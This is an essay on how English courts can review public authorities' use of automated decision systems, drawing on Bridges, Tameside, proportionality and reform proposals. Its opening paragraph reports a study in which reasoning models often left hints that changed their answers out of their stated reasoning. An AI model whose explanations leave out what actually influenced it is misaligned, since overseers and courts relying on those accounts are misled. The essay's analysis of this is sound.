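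A language model can state its reasons, but they may be an incomplete account of what it relied on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and studied the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a court should not assume that the stated reasons include everything that affected a recommendation.

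People's reasons are unreliable too. Oswald accepts that officials may give only part of their real reasons, and trusts judicial review, evidence and adversarial argument to counter this. Judges are particularly wary of new reasons an authority gives after its decision is challenged. Sales would apply the same caution to automated systems, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the result, though he would allow some room for later reasons where a system cannot give them immediately. Having reasons from the time of the decision is less useful as a safeguard with a language model, because those reasons can also be inaccurate.

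The council could instead run the model many times on the same letter, varying one detail, such as the family's surname or how often its phone number has changed. If the recommendations change consistently with that detail, it influences the result, whatever reasons appear in the model's explanation. The council could not repeat a housing officer's decision in this way. A court that wanted to know whether the model had relied on an irrelevant consideration would learn more from this experiment than from the model's explanation.

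## Whether courts can test the rationality of an automated system

Claimants can challenge an automated system on the ground of rationality or, where human rights are at stake, proportionality. Williams expects them to use these overlapping grounds against both an authority's choice of system and the system's outputs. For example, a household could rely on them to challenge a council's homelessness program that does nothing to keep people in their homes, even if officers make the final decisions and the council has removed every doubtful input.

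Williams relies mainly on proportionality to test the choice of system. A measure is unnecessary if a milder one would do, so a court might ask whether software that advises officials would have worked as well as software that replaces them. The court would then weigh the benefits against drawbacks such as opacity and harm to minority groups, including groups that the equality duty does not cover.

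She also argues that a discriminatory system is probably unnecessary. If an authority can manage without treating one group harshly, it is hard to see why it must treat another group that way. She cites *A v Home Secretary* (2004), in which the House of Lords condemned a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, but not British ones. Parliament had chosen to treat the two groups differently, whereas when a program's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, nobody has decided to spare the others, and the authority may be unable to even out the mistakes without making more of them.

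### Whether the means fit the end

Williams argues, counter-intuitively, that rationality can be stricter than proportionality in testing whether a measure suits its aim. Her example of weak review is *Quila* (2011), about a Home Office rule that sought to prevent forced marriages by refusing marriage visas to couples if either partner was under 21. On her reading, a measure can pass the suitability part of proportionality as long as there is "not nothing" to connect it to its aim.

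She contrasts this with two High Court cases on rationality. In *Wandsworth* (2003), the court struck down a decision of the Schools Adjudicator, who rules on disputes about school admissions, because it was "not rationally capable" of achieving its aim and the link between the two was "highly speculative". In *Law Society* (2010), a measure by the body that ran legal aid failed because it did more harm than good.

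Her claim covers only one part of proportionality. The Home Office still lost in *Quila* because its rule failed the later parts of the test. But a family that gets no caseworker may have no human right at stake, and so be unable to rely on proportionality. For that family, it matters a good deal whether judges follow *Wandsworth* or take their usual, more forgiving approach to rationality. Two High Court decisions, neither about software, are weak evidence that judges will follow *Wandsworth*.

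### Predictions that make themselves true

Williams would use these cases against feedback loops, in which a system helps create the thing it is supposed to detect. In her example, a program predicts that an offender will commit more crimes, so a judge chooses prison over a community sentence. Prison then makes the offender more likely to reoffend. She thinks such a system fits the language of both cases because it cannot rationally help and makes things worse.

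Accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. Suppose a program rates 100 offenders as high risk, and 40 of them would reoffend after a community sentence. If judges send all 100 to prison and 50 reoffend, the program's precision is 50% instead of 40%. The program looks more accurate because prison increased reoffending.

To win, a claimant would have to prove, among other things, that the scores changed the sentences, which is difficult if judges also give independent reasons, as the judge did in *Loomis*. The claimant would also have to prove that prison itself raised the reoffending rate. Simply comparing prisoners with people given community sentences would not establish this, because judges tend to imprison those who already seem more dangerous. Williams describes this effect of prison as well known but cites no research for it.

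The government could also reply that prison has other purposes, such as punishment and keeping offenders away from the public for a time. The irrational part may be imprisoning people because of a high score, rather than the prediction itself, since the same score could lead a judge to order drug treatment. A claimant might therefore do better to challenge that use of the score.

The council's program could also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 households score 70, and 40 of them would lose their homes without help. Caseworkers help them, and only 10 lose their homes. If the developer retrains the program on these results without recording who received help, the program will rate such households as fairly safe. Their scores may then fall below 60, and the council would withdraw the help that was working. This mistake would be easier to prove than the one in Williams's example,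 because the developer's records would show it. A council that knew about the mistake and kept using the program would struggle to explain how it helped prevent homelessness.

### What the police did not know in *Bridges*

Williams's model for this kind of technical scrutiny is *Bridges*, the facial recognition case. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. An officer gave evidence about the alerts between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018:

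| | Alerts | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

An alert about a woman was therefore much more likely to be wrong. The officer explained that many of the false alerts for women involved two people whose faces were so generic that the software kept matching them. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb". The officer also reported that 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones concerned people he classed as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias by sex or ethnicity.

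These figures could not support his conclusion, because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. The police deleted everyone else's data immediately, so nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. If equal numbers had walked past, the system wrongly flagged more men than women, even though its alerts about women were less reliable. The Court of Appeal accepted that deletion protected people's privacy, but pointed out that the software might still have a built-in bias that nobody could assess without the data. It also noted that the officer was not a technical expert.

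The police did not know what data the supplier had used to train the software. Dr Jain, a professor of computer science, told the court that the police could not assess the risk of bias without thoroughly evaluating who was in the data. A witness for the supplier said that the training set had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but withheld the details as commercially sensitive.

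The Court of Appeal said that it was not its role to decide between the two witnesses. Williams thinks it then did something very similar, and could hardly have avoided it, because telling the police that they had not done enough would have been little use without indicating what more to do. The court held that anyone checking for bias would need to know at least how many men and women, and how many people of different races, were in the database. The police had not satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias based on race or sex. Commercial confidentiality did not excuse them, because the equality duty was theirs alone.

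The lower court had been impressed that nobody would be stopped unless two people, at least one of them a police officer, decided to act on a match. The Court of Appeal did not count this in the police's favour, because the equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, not whether it gets a particular case right. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify faces, and a human check did not show the police whether their software was biased.

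Williams concludes that judges in future cases will need a detailed grasp of the technology. But the Court of Appeal was applying the equality duty and the right to private life, so her view that courts should examine software as closely on common-law grounds such as rationality is an inference. The police lost on privacy because they had no clear guidance on where to use the cameras or whom to put on the watchlist.

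The common-law duty to inquire gives courts a way to test an automated system. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer the question set by law. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an authority that relies on AI should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Sales also suggests that the duty could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias.

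The *Tameside* duty to inquire demands less of an authority than the equality duty in *Bridges*, where the court asked whether the police had done all they reasonably could. Citing a 2014 case, Huq explains that a court intervenes under *Tameside* only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had the information it needed. A council that accepted its supplier's plausible summary of test results might therefore breach the equality duty but satisfy the duty to inquire. The administrative law scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq would keep the standard, reasoning that the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about how well the system works.

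### Whether more to review means less deference

In her University of Oxford slides, Williams sums up her case for less deference by saying that automation offers a "greater surface area for admin law to bite". Her article applies this idea to conditions that must exist before an authority has power to act. In *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), the monopolies regulator could investigate a merger of bus companies only if it affected a substantial part of the United Kingdom. Williams reads the case as letting the court set a range of reasonable meanings for such a condition, from which the authority can choose. With a machine-learning system, the court would also have to decide which performance measure, such as sensitivity or precision, determines whether the system's answer is reasonable.

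Suppose a statute requires the council to help any household "likely" to lose its home. One officer might act on a 30% chance and another wait for 60%, and neither would have to state a figure. But a program needs a threshold, and if the council sets it at 90%, a judge can see at once that this is not what "likely" means.

The example supports Williams up to a point. The judge has more to examine, but the range of acceptable thresholds is no narrower. If the council chose 45%, a court could still say that the choice was the council's to make. To show that judges should also be stricter, Williams needs her other arguments that a flawed system affects more people and that an authority which can measure its system's bias has a stronger duty to correct it. Judges might defer more when a choice is explicit but technical, because they feel less able to say that it is wrong.

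### A kitemark for software

After *Bridges*, an authority might try to insist on seeing the training data before it buys a system. Williams thinks this may be commercially unrealistic. The supplier could instead evaluate the data and pass on the results, but then the authority would have to trust the supplier, and the supplier might worry that a detailed summary would reveal too much.

Williams therefore proposes a verifying body that could see the confidential data, much as the patent office sees inventors' secrets. It would check each system and give approved ones a "kitemark", named after the British mark for products that have passed safety tests. An authority that used an approved system would comply with the equality duty. The Court of Appeal left room for such a scheme when it mentioned independent verification.

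A mark would settle less than she suggests. The verifier might find that a homelessness program works equally well for men and women across England, but a council's residents might differ from the people in the training data. The council might also set a different threshold, or the supplier might update the program after the test. Since a council cannot delegate its equality duty, a court would probably expect it to check at least that the approval covered the way it used the program. The mark would still spare every council from negotiating for the same secret data, and small councils would gain most from that.

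Sales has suggested a related idea, an algorithm commission to which courts could refer cases that appear to involve a systemic problem. Unlike Williams's body, which would examine systems before anyone used them, the commission would help judges after something had gone wrong.

### Getting a system before a judge

Judicial review procedure makes it hard for a claimant to examine software. A claimant must start promptly, and at the latest within three months of the events. There is usually no disclosure, which Lord Bingham called potentially "costly, time-consuming, oppressive and unnecessary". The court admits expert evidence only where it reasonably needs it, and a claimant must show an arguable case before the court will hear the claim in full. A household that scored 58 might not learn within three months that a program was involved, let alone find an expert to criticise it.

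Authorities can also end a case before judgment by giving up the system, as they did with the visa-streaming tool and the A-level algorithm in August 2020. The visa claim had got as far as written grounds, including an argument about automation bias. American cases can end the same way. In Houston, teachers challenged privately developed scores that put their jobs at risk. The court refused to dismiss the claim because the teachers had no meaningful way to check the calculations, and the school district then settled and stopped using the scores.

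Few systems get that far. The Public Law Project's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in government decision-making as of 2025, according to the charity's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The charity warns that such tools may develop unlawfully without judicial scrutiny.

A claimant may want to challenge the whole system, since a flaw in software affects everyone it assesses. *R (A)* (2021), a Supreme Court judgment by Lord Sales and Lord Burnett, makes this difficult. When a claimant challenges a policy itself, the court asks whether officials can operate it lawfully. The policy fails if it is clear from the outset that its requirements will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The justices rejected a looser test of whether a scheme carried an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because it would draw judges into statistical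 exercises they are poorly equipped to carry out.

That ruling seems to be less of an obstacle to challenging written rules than to challenging learned patterns. If the council's program closes every file below 60 and nobody may reopen one, the claimant can identify the unlawful cases in advance. If a model wrongly gives low scores to one at-risk household in five, nobody can identify those households in advance, and the claim begins to look like the statistical exercise that the court wanted to avoid. Yet Williams hopes that rationality review will catch feedback loops and uneven error rates, which show up only in statistics.

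Sales suggests several ways around these obstacles. He would apply the duty of candour before a claim begins, because a claimant needs to know how a system works to show an arguable case. He thinks courts should be more willing to extend time limits and admit expert evidence, and may have to let each side cross-examine the other's experts. They could protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the code, as they do in intellectual property cases. He also mentions a suggestion from Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens (2020), *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, that courts adjust the standard of review to how opaque a system is.

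Sales's most useful proposal is that, where there are signs of a systemic problem, the authority should have to explain how the system operates and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case. Courts already expect a party to explain matters that only it knows about, and may draw adverse conclusions if it stays silent. Sales still says that the structural approach to review "should be treated with caution", in line with *R (A)*.

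Candour alone would not have been enough in *Bridges*, because the police could truthfully have said that they did not know what was in the training data. If the authority bears the burden of explanation, that answer counts against it, which would give councils a reason to demand better information from suppliers before signing a contract. The claimant would still need some initial sign of a systemic problem, and one family with one low score is unlikely to have one. Sales suggests that courts could group similar claims, which might help if the families could find each other.

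Claimants who win might also get less than they hope for. If one decision is unlawful, thousands of earlier ones may be too. Sales thinks courts may have to design orders that give an authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system rather than scrap it.

### Reform outside the courts

The Law Commission expresses its doubts about judicial review in one sentence of its September 2025 programme and gives no detailed reasons. The procedural obstacles that Sales lists are probably the best support for those doubts. The Commission also notes in the programme that authorities' internal reviews settle far more benefit, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, so officials would still have to find most mistakes even if judicial review improved.

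The Commission will begin by identifying significant systems across government and the legal barriers they face. It will then look for general solutions and work with particular departments. It may recommend a general legal framework, reforms for individual departments or a guide to good practice. By early December 2026, it had apparently published no proposals.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and urged the government to introduce an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee also objected that technology companies can pass liability to the bodies that use their systems, even though those bodies are often worse placed to prevent harm. The police in *Bridges* were in a similar position.

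Williams does not rely on courts alone either. In June 2021, a few months before her article appeared, she, Binns and Edwards completed *Legal and regulatory frameworks governing the use of automated decision making*, a Legal Education Foundation briefing paper for a workshop on the Law Commission's priorities. The paper calls for urgent reform. Its abstract describes data protection, equality law, judicial review and contract law as together "complex, piecemeal and insufficient to secure transparency". The three were particularly concerned that existing law makes it harder to find and fix problems at the design stage, before anyone suffers harm.

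Their paper is compatible with her article, which shows how judges could improve existing law and proposes the kitemark for a task that judges cannot perform. After the workshop, the Legal Education Foundation recommended that the Commission look abroad for models with independent accuracy checks, public registers of systems and affordable redress. It also wanted the rules to cover software that only assists an official. However, as Huq points out, the safeguards that came into force in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the decision. A family whose housing officer considers the score before refusing help therefore has no right under those safeguards to contest the decision, and must rely on the common law or other legislation.
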